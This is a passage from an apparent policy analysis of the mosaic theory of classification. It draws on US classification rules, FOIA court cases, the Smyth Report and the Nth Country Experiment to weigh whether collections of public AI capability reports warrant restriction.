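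The distinction also makes Quist's rule very hard to refute. If a compilation reveals a secret, Quist can reply that it was really an association, that the compiler added something, or that someone should have classified one of the items. Quist responds this way to *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a 1982 case in which an appeals court accepted the compilation argument.

Quist's ban no longer applies if the compiler has added substantive information, such as an expert's judgment of which data are reliable. Officials should then classify the result if the addition is itself secret, or if it reveals a secret when combined with the existing material. Quist regards this as the ordinary test for any document, so compilations need no special theory.

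### Effort as a reason for secrecy

Quist considers and rejects an exception for compilations that took substantial effort to make and that an adversary would need about the same effort to produce. The argument for it is that governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could produce by well-known methods, because producing the data would use up the adversary's resources. A guideline from the Manhattan Project set "substantial" effort at 15 person-years.

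Quist answers that the scientific cases involve expertise, whereas anyone with enough patience can make a mere compilation. This is the weakest part of the argument. If the reason for secrecy is to make adversaries use up their resources, the kind of work shouldn't matter. An adversary who can't spare 15 person-years can't do the work, whether it takes expertise or only patience.

The exception would rarely apply to a repository of public AI reports, though. Five working days spent building a list of links is less than a five-hundredth of 15 person-years. A large expert synthesis might take closer to 15 person-years, but Quist's rule for added expertise would already cover it.

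Quist draws support from commercial law. US copyright law protects the selection or arrangement of facts, such as the choice of names in a social register, but not the facts themselves. Most courts at the time gave no weight to the labour of collecting them, although a minority protected "the compiler's industry". Trade-secret law likewise doesn't protect a combination of common workshop practices unless somebody has added a special insight.

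These comparisons prove fairly little. Copyright depends on originality, but a complete list of addresses can be unoriginal and still useful to a burglar. The trade-secret comparison supports the opposing view. A court that Quist quotes held that a trade secret can consist of parts that are all "in the public domain" if their unique combination gives a competitive advantage. Quist would attribute that advantage to the insight behind the combination, but the keystone principle forbids a secret whose parts are all public.

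### The case for classifying some compilations

Under the Defense Department's 1982 rules, officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, except in "unusual circumstances" when the combination provides "an added factor that warrants classification". Quist, who quotes the rules, suspects that the department needed this exception because its staff gave each paragraph its own classification. Someone judging a paragraph in isolation can miss what it reveals when read with the next one. Partly for that reason, the Department of Energy didn't mark its nuclear documents by paragraph.

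The phrase "added factor" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The 2009 order is much narrower because it requires an official to identify a relationship and describe the damage that disclosing it would do.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme after the war, changed its position on compilations during the 1950s. In 1950 it told a contractor to give a file of Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could combine them to estimate a Top Secret figure. By 1958 its monthly bulletin stated that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified". A 1959 bulletin explained how a collection of apparently unclassified data could reveal secrets. It might connect ordinary technical data with a particular programme or reveal a significant total. For example, enough shipping records can show how much a plant produces, even if each one shows only a trivial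 quantity of material.

The commission sought to protect totals by classifying enough individual records that too few remained unclassified to reveal the total. Suppose a plant makes 100 shipments and an analyst needs 60 records for a good estimate of its output. By the formula above, officials must classify 100 − 60 + 1 = 41 records, leaving only 59 unclassified. The commission argued that this was not excessive because officials should judge a record by what it reveals when combined with other information. Quist cites the bulletin as consistent with the rule against classifying compilations, but it is consistent only because the commission classified individual records instead of the collection.

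The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, said a collection could justify classification if it adds the information that its contents are complete for their purpose or that they represent an official evaluation. These are stronger grounds than size alone. An adversary who rebuilds the collection from public sources gets the same entries but doesn't know whether anything is missing, and can't reproduce the government's opinion of them. The argument that an adversary could compile the entries unaided is therefore a good one against classifying the entries, but not against classifying the government's evaluation of them.

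Some of the strongest criticism of classifying compilations came from inside the military. In 1956 the Secretary of Defense had a special committee examine the department's handling of secrets. Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, chaired it, and the other members were four retired senior officers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The Coolidge Committee gave the classification of compilations as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible" by trying to withhold information it no longer could. The criticism is more persuasive because such a group had little reason to be careless about military secrets. But the committee was objecting to the department's practice, and its remark doesn't show that a compilation can never reveal anything new.

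### How many missile silos?

Any rule that depends on quantity needs a threshold. *Classification of Compilations of Information* recounts a puzzle from 1982 in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The puzzle is how to classify a list of 23 locations, or of 498 or 499.

Each silo's location is unclassified, but the full list of 500 is secret. If a clerk starts with one location and adds the others one at a time, the list must become secret at some number. Somebody has to choose that number, because no silo is more sensitive than the one before it.

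The choice becomes less arbitrary if officials know what an attacker wants. Suppose an enemy would strike first only if it could locate at least 490 of the 500 silos. Officials can then protect any 11 locations and let the other 489 circulate. But a saboteur who wants to damage one silo needs only one location. The rest of the list adds almost nothing for that purpose, so there is no useful threshold.

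Government guidance has often not specified how complete a collection must be before it is classified. Some rules for communications security equipment treated individual inventory reports as unclassified, but classified a "substantially complete" list of the equipment at one facility. Quist asks whether that means 75 percent, 85, 95 or 99. This vagueness also creates a legal problem, because staff who are authorized only to apply guidance would be making a new classification decision if they chose a percentage themselves.

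Officials can avoid the problem by setting the threshold as low as possible. In another example from the National Archives, one report of an outage in a military theatre is unclassified, and two or more in the same document are Secret. Staff can apply this rule consistently, but it makes a document Secret even if its two reports are unrelated, while the same reports remain unclassified in separate documents.

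### A table of AI test results

Suppose a clerk at a private organisation copies 40 published scores from AI hacking tests into one table, with each model's name, the date and the cost of the run. US officials can't classify the table under the 2009 order, however alarming it looks, because the government doesn't own, produce or control it.

An agency that made the same table could argue that the government had produced it. Quist would object that the government doesn't control the 40 scores, so it can't make them secret by copying them. The case may well arise, because an executive order of June 2026 directs national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

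The agency would next have to identify a damaging relationship that no single source reveals. A trend in hacking ability would not qualify if AISI's report is among the sources, because AISI has already published estimates of how fast that ability is growing. A column showing which models anyone can download and run without the developer's filters might qualify, since combining it with the scores would show which capable model is easiest to misuse. The agency could treat the two columns like the weight and height of widget A, classifying only the combination as Secret. But anyone with the public reports could rejoin the columns by model name in a few minutes, so the classification would protect very little.

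The rules lead to different results depending on whether an expert has also rated how far to trust each score. This comparison assumes that a government agency made the table:

| Rule | Clerk's table of 40 scores | Same table with expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 order | Classify only if the scores together reveal a new and damaging relationship | Same test, with the ratings included |
| Quist's rule | Leave open | Classify if the ratings are secret, or reveal a secret beside the scores |
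| Defense Department's added factor | Normally leave open | Classify if the ratings count as an added factor |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1959 | Withhold enough individual scores in advance | Same, and judge the ratings by what they reveal beside the scores |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Classify only if its completeness is sensitive | Classify if the official evaluation is sensitive |
| Rejected exception for effort | Leave open, since the work takes days | Covered by Quist's rule on expertise |

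No rule in the table gives a strong reason to hide the plain scores, unless they reveal an unpublished relationship. The case for restriction is stronger for the ratings and for any assurance that the list is complete. A private keeper with no power to classify could apply the same reasoning by publishing the scores and considering more carefully who should see the ratings.

The directive also has provisions for web pages and databases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials mark a web page according to its own content, whatever the classification of the pages it links to, so a bare list of links would usually stay unclassified. A searchable database is harder to mark because each query can produce a different combination of items. If the system can't determine the right marking for each result, officials must by default treat every result as if it were as sensitive as the most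 sensitive information in the database, so one secret combination could restrict thousands of harmless searches.

Under the order, officials may reclassify information that they have declassified and released only if they can recover it without drawing undue attention to it. For material on the internet, the directive tells them to consider how often people have opened it and whether anyone has copied it. A private keeper who regretted publishing a popular repository would face the same practical difficulty, since taking it down wouldn't remove the copies and might draw attention to them.

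## How have courts treated the mosaic argument?

Courts mostly consider compilations when someone outside the government requests one and an agency refuses to release it. In the United States, these disputes usually arise under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. An agency may refuse under nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers records properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. When only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest, a duty known as segregability.

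The Freedom of Information Act puts the burden of proof on the agency and tells judges to consider the matter afresh. In practice, an official submits a sworn statement about the danger, and judges ask only whether the explanation is "logical and plausible", the standard in the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1. The department distinguishes a compilation argument, in which the government holds all the items, from a mosaic argument, in which an adversary combines something the government holds with material that is already public. Judges don't always make this distinction.

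### From a former spy to the Supreme Court

In 1972 the CIA went to court to stop Victor Marchetti, a former officer, from publishing secrets he had signed an agreement to keep. The appeals court in United States v. Marchetti sided with the agency and explained why judges should hesitate to overrule it about a single fact. *Classification of Compilations of Information* quotes the court's observation that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter greatly to someone who sees the wider scene.

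The word "mosaic" appeared six years later, in Halkin v. Helms. Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the interception of their messages, and the National Security Agency refused to confirm whose messages it had collected. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal and compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous pieces. In 1980 the same court used a jigsaw puzzle as the comparison when it let the CIA withhold the names and fees of lawyers the agency had hired.

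The Supreme Court accepted the mosaic argument in CIA v. Sims (1985). Two people had asked the CIA who carried out MKULTRA, its research programme on controlling human behaviour, which involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. The Court held that a law protecting intelligence sources covered the researchers. It also let the CIA withhold the institutions' names, because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. The Court said that officials who know "the whole picture" are better placed than judges to decide what a small detail would reveal.

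In each of these cases, the government wanted to withhold information it had not released, and the mosaic argument was a reason to let it do so even though the information looked unimportant. None of the cases was about collecting documents that were already public.

### A bulletin with 12,334 entries

A much closer precedent for a repository is *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. The committee, a Quaker organisation, had asked for the Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which appeared every two weeks and listed research reports by the department's scientists and contractors. Each entry gave a report's title, author, date, contract number and subject, and sometimes a summary. The reports themselves were classified or had limited circulation, but every entry was unclassified because the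 bulletins left out Top Secret reports and any entry that would itself have contained classified information. The department refused to release the bulletins because of what the entries might show together.

It worried that a reader of the whole series could see where American weapons research was heading. The committee replied that the most important projects would disappear from the bulletins, because a project's reports became Top Secret when it came close to success. Abandoned projects disappeared too, so a reader couldn't tell whether a missing project was close to success or had failed.

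The judges were not persuaded, because a spy who knows that a missing project has either failed or become Top Secret still knows where to look. Suppose the bulletins cover 1,000 projects and 40 disappear in a year, half because they failed and half because they became Top Secret. A spy who investigates a project at random has a 2 percent chance of picking a newly Top Secret one. Choosing among those that disappeared raises the chance to 50 percent.

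The committee also relied on segregability, the requirement that an agency release the harmless parts of a record. It argued that the department should therefore release every unclassified entry. The court answered that this would abolish the compilation argument, since an agency needs that argument only when the individual items are unclassified.

Judge Edward Becker, writing for the majority, then distinguished three problems that a collection of harmless entries might cause, and warned that there could be others. One is that the order in which the reports appeared might reveal something that no single report does. Becker thought segregability could deal with this, because the department could delete the dates and release the rest.

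How many entries the department could safely release was a harder question. One would do no significant damage, and two or three probably wouldn't either, but at some number a reader could guess the whole picture, as with an incomplete jigsaw. This is the same puzzle as the 500 missile silos. Segregability suggests releasing as many entries as possible short of that number. The judges were "most reluctant" to say what the number was and deferred to the expertise of the department, which wanted secrecy. The department didn't have to name a number either, so it could withhold all 12,334 entries even if nobody could guess the picture from fewer than 6,000.

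The remaining problem was that an expert might draw inferences from several reports on related topics. How much an expert could infer would depend on how much each entry said, which the two sides disputed. David Johnson, the committee's witness, had looked at four of the 26 bulletins from 1983 and found that "very few" reports had summaries. Paul Robey, a Defense Department official, reported that 9,083 of the year's 12,334 entries had one, or about 74 percent. But the department hadn't kept copies of the bulletins, so Robey had counted entries in a computer file that changed from time to time.

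A footnote in the opinion estimates that Johnson had reviewed about 475 entries. That is the average for one bulletin, and four bulletins would have contained about 1,900. With a sample of that size, chance can't explain the gap between "very few" and 74 percent. Perhaps the printed bulletins omitted summaries that the file contained, or the two witnesses meant different things by a summary. The majority sent the case back to the lower court to find out.

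It also asked the lower court to look into a government catalogue held by public libraries. Johnson had testified that a "significant number" of the entries appeared there in much the same form. The majority thought there might be no problem if the catalogue listed the entries in exactly the same form and order. If the bulletins arranged them differently, a reader might still learn something from the arrangement. By this reasoning, a plain copy of somebody else's public list of AI capability reports would be harmless, but a newly sorted table of the same reports might not be.

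Judge Leonard Garth dissented. He argued that the majority had already accepted that the titles alone might reveal too much, so the number of entries with summaries did not matter and the department should win. This is a fair criticism of the majority's logic, but the majority seems to have wanted some evidence that the danger was real before it deferred, which is more than many later courts have asked for.

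By the time the lower court took up the case again, the Defense Department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The committee argued that the department could therefore edit the old bulletins in the same way. *Classification of Compilations of Information* reports, citing the committee's lawyer, that the court refused. As of 1991 the court had filed no written opinion, so it left no published answer about the catalogue.

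### Other lists, other results

An earlier case involved the same bulletins. For several years the Defense Department issued their indexes, which listed report titles, as unclassified documents, then started classifying them because they seemed to reveal research trends. In Florence v. Department of Defense (1976), a federal trial court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. All the titles were unclassified, so the department gave up and released the indexes in full. The court never ruled on whether officials may classify a compilation. It applied segregability entry by entry, which the Third Circuit refused to do 11 years later.

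The decision in Halperin v. National Security Council (1978) seems to have depended on the order of a list of titles. Morton Halperin, who had once worked for the council, asked for the titles of the policy memoranda it had issued since January 1969. The council objected that some titles were classified, so he narrowed his request to the unclassified ones. Officials said that even these would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the president and how the government reacted to events. The court agreed that the council could withhold the list, which was chronological and dated. But it left Halperin free to ask for any existing list with the titles in "scrambled" sequence, apparently because it thought much of the harm would come from revealing the timing.

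In Taylor v. Department of the Army (1982), a newspaper reporter wanted the Army's readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. Each unit had ratings in four areas, for a total of 672. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the full set released and pointed out that 168 people could each ask about one unit. The Army said it would notice any such attempt early and refuse.

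The D.C. Circuit reversed the order. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982), the judges held that agencies' sworn statements about classification deserve "the utmost deference". By then the Army had changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, which is roughly what the keystone principle would have required from the start.

The Army's answer to the trial judge was good only because the Army held all the ratings and every request had to go through it. Someone can download 168 published capability reports from a dozen websites without asking anyone. The more easily an adversary can get the pieces one at a time, the less Taylor supports restricting the set.

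### Public records in scattered places

The Supreme Court came closest to protecting a collection of public facts in a case about privacy. In Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989), journalists asked the FBI for its "rap sheet" on a businessman whose family company had alleged links to organised crime. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions, and much of this information is already public because anyone can read court files. The Court still ruled that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet. It found that the scattered originals had a "practical obscurity", and it saw a vast difference between records that a diligent search might find and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse".

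This argument rests on the effort needed to assemble the records. The rap sheet may reveal nothing that the court files lack, but few people would visit every courthouse where someone might once have faced charges. American classification rules, as the previous section explained, don't recognise harm that comes only from saving people that effort.

Two differences weaken the comparison with AI capability reports. In 1989, searching the original records meant travelling or writing to distant offices, whereas most system cards are easy to find online. The Court was also protecting a person from exposure, which a single curious neighbour can cause, but an adversary who reads about a model's hacking scores still has to do something difficult with them to cause harm.

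Courts have sometimes been less willing to accept speculation in privacy cases than in security ones. In 1982 a trial judge let the Navy withhold figures on the drugs dispensed by Congress's physician. The figures named no patients, but the judge thought that someone who already knew something about a politician's health could use them to infer more. The following year the D.C. Circuit held that a mere possibility was not enough and sent the case back.

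Defendants have since used the mosaic argument against the government, which had long relied on it but now opposed it. In United States v. Maynard (2010), the D.C. Circuit cited CIA v. Sims in ruling that police had learned far more by tracking a suspect's car for four weeks than anyone could by watching a single journey, even though every journey was on public roads. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the idea when the case reached the Supreme Court in 2012.

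### After September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies used the mosaic argument more often and to protect larger blocks of information. Immigration officials closed every deportation hearing they considered of "special interest" to the terrorism investigation. They argued that details from the hearings, such as how someone had entered the country, might look harmless but would let terrorists work out what investigators knew.

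Two appeals courts heard much the same evidence in 2002 and disagreed. In Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft, the Sixth Circuit accepted that the fear might be justified but rejected the blanket closure because immigration judges could close individual hearings where they found a danger. The detainees and their lawyers also remained free to describe what had happened, so the policy didn't keep the information secret. The court worried that the same argument would justify secrecy in anything remotely connected with national security.

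In North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft, the Third Circuit upheld the closures by two votes to one, with Becker again writing the opinion and again declining to second-guess officials about security. The courts also disagreed about whether the Constitution gives the public a right to attend deportation hearings, so the split wasn't only about mosaics. But Detroit Free Press shows that a court can accept a mosaic argument and still demand a narrower remedy. The keeper of a report collection could likewise restrict only the few entries that complete a dangerous picture.

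Civil liberties groups also sued in 2001 for the names of people the government had detained after the September 11 attacks. In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld the government's refusal to release them by two votes to one. The requesters pointed out that detainees were free to tell anyone about their detention. The majority thought a complete official list would still help al-Qaeda check which of its members investigators had found. That resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's view that a collection can be sensitive because readers know it is complete. Judge David Tatel dissented and accused the majority of deferring uncritically to the government.

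An agency's refusals to release records can themselves reveal information. If the FBI released its notes on every search that found nothing but withheld them when it had something to hide, the missing notes would show which searches had found something. In Bassiouni v. CIA (2004), another appeals court concluded that in such cases "the only way to keep secrets is to maintain silence uniformly". In 2017, the State Department similarly argued that an expert could look at a gap in an alphabetical list of countries and predict which country belonged there.

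Ryan Shapiro, an MIT doctoral student who had filed dozens of requests about FBI investigations, tested how far this reasoning goes. The FBI at first claimed it could withhold almost all its notes on processing requests for investigative files from the previous 25 years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this "sweeping policy" as inconsistent with FOIA, according to its later opinion in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2017). The FBI then made a narrower claim, and the judge allowed it to withhold notes about 42 earlier requests and, as Lawfare reported, to decide future cases individually.

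Shapiro also asked the FBI for records about mosaics. In 1982 its director, William Webster, had published an article describing "Operation Mosaic", a test of how requesters could combine released records to expose informants and investigations. Records of that test might have provided rare evidence on whether the danger is real. An internal search slip listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one of Shapiro's searches, but the FBI then said that they were not responsive or that it had destroyed them. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (December 2019), the D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate and sent the case back. It did not rule on whether the mosaic argument is sound.

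### Can anyone prove a mosaic claim wrong?

The most influential criticism came from David Pozen, then a law student, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen considered the mosaic argument "essentially valid" as an account of how intelligence services work, but argued that agencies' claims based on it were unfalsifiable, open to abuse and liable to cover far too much. Pozen wanted judges to examine those claims more closely.

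Such a claim is hard to refute. To show that a document is harmless, a requester would have to know every other piece an adversary might hold, and the agency can decline to list those pieces because a list would help the adversary. The requester also can't rebut the claim by pointing out that the document is dull, since the argument is that dull documents matter.

*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the idea that insignificant facts can become significant in combination, which few people dispute, from the arguments built on it. The controversy begins when officials use the idea to justify withholding a record, silencing a speaker or collecting private information. The fact that some combinations are dangerous doesn't prove that a particular one is, much less that secrecy does more good than harm.

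The government replies that judges lack the context to tell how much a piece of information matters. An intelligence official may know that a foreign service already has nine of the ten pieces it needs, and a judge who sees only the tenth can't see its value. The D.C. Circuit made the same point in the 2003 case about detainees, saying that judges are in "an extremely poor position" to second-guess the executive on national security. This justifies some deference, but it doesn't justify accepting a vague statement, because an official who knows about the other nine pieces could describe them to the judge privately in a classified statement, which judges do accept.

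The reply would also be much weaker from somebody who keeps a repository of public reports, because every piece is available for inspection. A keeper who claims that two columns are dangerous together can show them to a few trusted experts and ask what they infer. The claim could therefore be shown to be wrong, unlike most of those Pozen criticised.

Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, tried to measure how much judges defer. Perlin collected federal rulings on Exemption 1 from after President Obama's classification order of December 2009, taking every case found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. This gave 106 entries, some of them from the same lawsuit. Without looking at who had won, Perlin scored the government's sworn statements from 0 (clearly inadequate) to 3 (clearly adequate). A statement that merely repeated the wording of the executive order scored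 low, while one that explained how a particular release would cause a particular harm scored high. Ten Yale students scored a sample of the statements, and their averages matched Perlin's scores.

| Quality of the government's statement | Rulings | Refusal upheld | Undecided or sent back | Refusal overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
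| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Judges overturned only five of 106 refusals. They upheld 76 percent of refusals that rested on clearly inadequate statements. Perlin found no statistically significant link between the quality of a statement and the result, and concludes that most courts "simply rubberstamp" the government's claims.

The figures support that conclusion less firmly than Perlin suggests. Good statements won 9 percentage points more often, and the samples are small. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12 points in favour of bad statements to 30 points in favour of good ones, so quality could matter quite a lot without the difference being statistically significant. The study also covers all Exemption 1 disputes and doesn't separate those that involved a mosaic argument. The 76 percent is still striking, because judges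 who applied their stated standard would usually respond to an inadequate statement by asking for a better one, and they did that in only 3 of 21 cases.

Perlin also recounts a case that began in 1981, when the Washington Post asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute grew to 2,000 documents, and the court took the unusual step of appointing a special master to examine a sample. When the Defense Department looked again at what it had withheld, it released numerous documents, including one that contained the text of an Associated Press news report.

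Courts have largely ignored the call for more scrutiny of the mosaic argument. In a 2022 ruling for the CIA, the appeals court in New York still compared minor intelligence details to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

### Private collections of public documents

FOIA cases decide whether an agency must hand over a record it holds, not whether a private person may gather documents that are already public. Even if the Quaker committee had lost on every point in court, it could still have gone to a library, copied entries from the public catalogue and arranged them however it liked.

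Courts have also given special weight to official confirmation. The Department of Justice reads the cases as allowing an agency to keep a fact classified even if newspapers have widely reported it, unless the government has officially acknowledged it. One reason is that a foreign government may have to react to an official admission, even if it could ignore a rumour. A private keeper who copies a score from a company's system card doesn't provide that official confirmation.

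Marchetti is the only case above in which a court stopped somebody from publishing, and the ruling rested on a secrecy agreement. A keeper who had signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company might be in a similar position, at least towards that company, but most keepers haven't signed one. The best-known attempt to restrain a publisher who had made no such promise was United States v. The Progressive (1979), which concerned a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

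A Second World War case is closer to the situation of a private keeper. Edmund Heine gathered facts about the American aircraft industry from newspapers, magazines, technical catalogues and conversations, and sent digests of them to Germany before the United States entered the war. A jury convicted him of espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1945. Judge Learned Hand's opinion gave two reasons: the sources were lawfully open to anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" them, and the armed forces had not tried to keep them secret. Later courts have followed this approach. *Classification of Compilations of Information* records that an appeals court in a 1978 espionage case approved a jury instruction that military information doesn't count as national defence information if the government has made it public and anyone can lawfully find it.

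Hand's opinion makes it hard to treat a repository of public capability reports as espionage, even if a hostile state reads it regularly. It offers much less reassurance that the repository is safe. Heine's contacts in Germany could have subscribed to the same magazines, but they presumably wanted the digests because someone else had already done the sifting.

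## What does nuclear history show about assembling public facts?

Learned Hand's court cleared Edmund Heine partly because the armed forces had not tried to keep the facts in his digests secret. Physicists, by contrast, began keeping facts about nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that researchers in the United States held back several papers from early 1940, and by June a committee of scientists was reviewing work on fission before journals could print it. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists also tested graphite, but they got the measurement wrong and spent the rest of the war on an alternative they could never get enough of.

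This seems to support the claim by Lewis and colleagues that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Withholding one measurement may have done more than any control on collections of the other papers could have. But Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Germany decided in about October 1941 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, so the missing paper may not have changed the outcome.

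### The government's own compilation

In March 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account of it. The government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2017) writes in *The Smyth Report* that he knows of no other case in which a government published the history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

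Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds two motives for the Smyth Report. The scientific administrators who proposed it wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted the report to show the project's workers, about 500,000 people, what they could now say. They could discuss anything in the report, but disclosing anything else might bring prosecution under the Espionage Act. Groves thought that without a clear line the secrets would leak out bit by bit. According to Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), he even asked Smyth to name more people in the report, because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

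Officials made this compilation partly to protect secrets. Their rules allowed an item if people already knew it, if it was fairly obvious, or if it had no real bearing on making bombs. The censors released basic physics but cut work that would have been hard to reproduce. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry removed because an average scientist couldn't get the supplies needed to repeat that work. The finished report has two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium production site, though it used a fifth of the project's resources.

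Several people argued before publication that the report would help the Soviet Union, and the British agreed to its release only under pressure. Some critics thought Groves had protected the wrong things, because he worried about details but released the outline, including which methods of producing bomb material had worked. A country that knew the outline could skip the failed methods and would learn the details as it went along. An expert who marks the right answers in a list of contradictory claims gives readers the same benefit.

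The Soviets soon published a careful Russian translation of the Smyth Report. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined it in 1948, he found a sentence about an operating problem at Hanford that had appeared in the first American printing but was deleted from the Princeton University Press edition. The translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, so Kramish concluded that they had compared the two and that the Soviets had certainly noticed the point. A reader with both editions can see what the censors first allowed and then decided to remove, which neither edition shows alone. Kramish's inference isn't certain, because the translators could have found the sentence in the 1945 British edition, which also kept it. Trackers that log every change to a system card now make such comparisons automatically.

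Smyth looked back on the dispute in 1962 in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*. He called it "quite impossible to estimate" how far published information or espionage had helped other countries. He thought that neither had mattered much compared with the basic principles, which scientists everywhere knew by 1940, and the certainty that an atomic bomb could be made. The bombing of Hiroshima had revealed that it could, which he called "the great disclosure". He added that the Soviet Union quickly built a hydrogen bomb even though the United States never released official information on its own.

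Smyth was defending his own report, and the Soviet case is a poor test of how much the report could help another country, because the Soviets also had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had given them a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. They had little left to learn from the censored report, but a country without spies might have learned more.

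His point about the great disclosure still matters for capability reports, because they mostly disclose that something can be done. AISI's Zero Energy report shows that a model can break into a hardened network, but not how. The first report of such an ability makes that disclosure, so a keeper who adds nine similar reports discloses little more, except to readers who doubted the first.

### Restricted Data

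The Smyth Report set limits on what people who had worked on the project could disclose. Congress went much further the next year. Quist writes that Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have restricted technical information related to basic nuclear science, but not the science itself. Legislators found the two hard to separate, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for secrecy. A committee added the strict provision to the bill that April, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013).

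The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material or using it for power. The 1954 act that replaced it has almost the same definition and explicitly mentions weapon design.

Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in two ways that matter for compilations. First, anything that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment somebody thinks of it, without an official having to decide that it is secret, which is why officials call it "born classified". Officials can only remove information from the category. Second, the government does not have to own, produce or control the information, whereas the 2009 executive order requires this for other secrets. If a physicist with no government connection worked out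 part of a weapon design, the notes would be Restricted Data before anyone else had seen them.

That is at least how officials have read the law. A Physics World review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* quotes the more careful statement that the act "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret.

The law could apply to someone who only combines public facts. On most subjects, the government can't classify what a private person adds by compiling such facts, but in nuclear weapons work, the insight that links two published facts could itself be Restricted Data. The keystone principle is supposed to make such insights impossible by forbidding officials to divide a nuclear secret into wholly unclassified parts, but officials can apply it only to the parts they control.

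### Can three physicists design a bomb from a library?

In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, secretly began to test how much protection this secrecy gave. The aim, quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified technology. The laboratory called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

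The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, describes how the experiment worked. The first participants were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal whether an idea was right.

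The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three years and about three person-years of effort. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, and in April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", judging the design without building it. Dobson and Selden believed the design was credible without a real explosion. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, had told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

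Outsiders can't check that verdict because government reviewers removed the main conclusions and most of the technical content from the public version of the report. That version includes a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but the Nuclear Museum notes that it is so heavily redacted that their disagreements are unclear. The team had chosen the harder of two approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and admitted that they could have finished "much sooner" with the other. In a passage that wasn't redacted, Eby and Germain pointed out that a government might care more about speed. Three years may therefore overstate how long the task required.

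The participants were also unusual. Frank ranked the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They could use the laboratory's computers and two decades of literature that the wartime designers had lacked, and they knew from the start that a bomb could work. The experiment is good evidence that very able people could turn scattered publications into a design, but not that the publications would have been enough for anyone else or that the three could have built the bomb they designed.

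The laboratory also didn't give a second team a reading list and compare the results, so the experiment doesn't show how much a collection would have helped. It does suggest that a perfect collection could have saved a team this good at most three person-years, and probably much less, because the team also had to do the physics. Three person-years is a fifth of the 15 that the Manhattan Project guideline treated as substantial effort.

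The saving is also tiny compared with what it takes to make a bomb. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants for producing the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. A staff of 300 would put in three person-years of work in less than four days.

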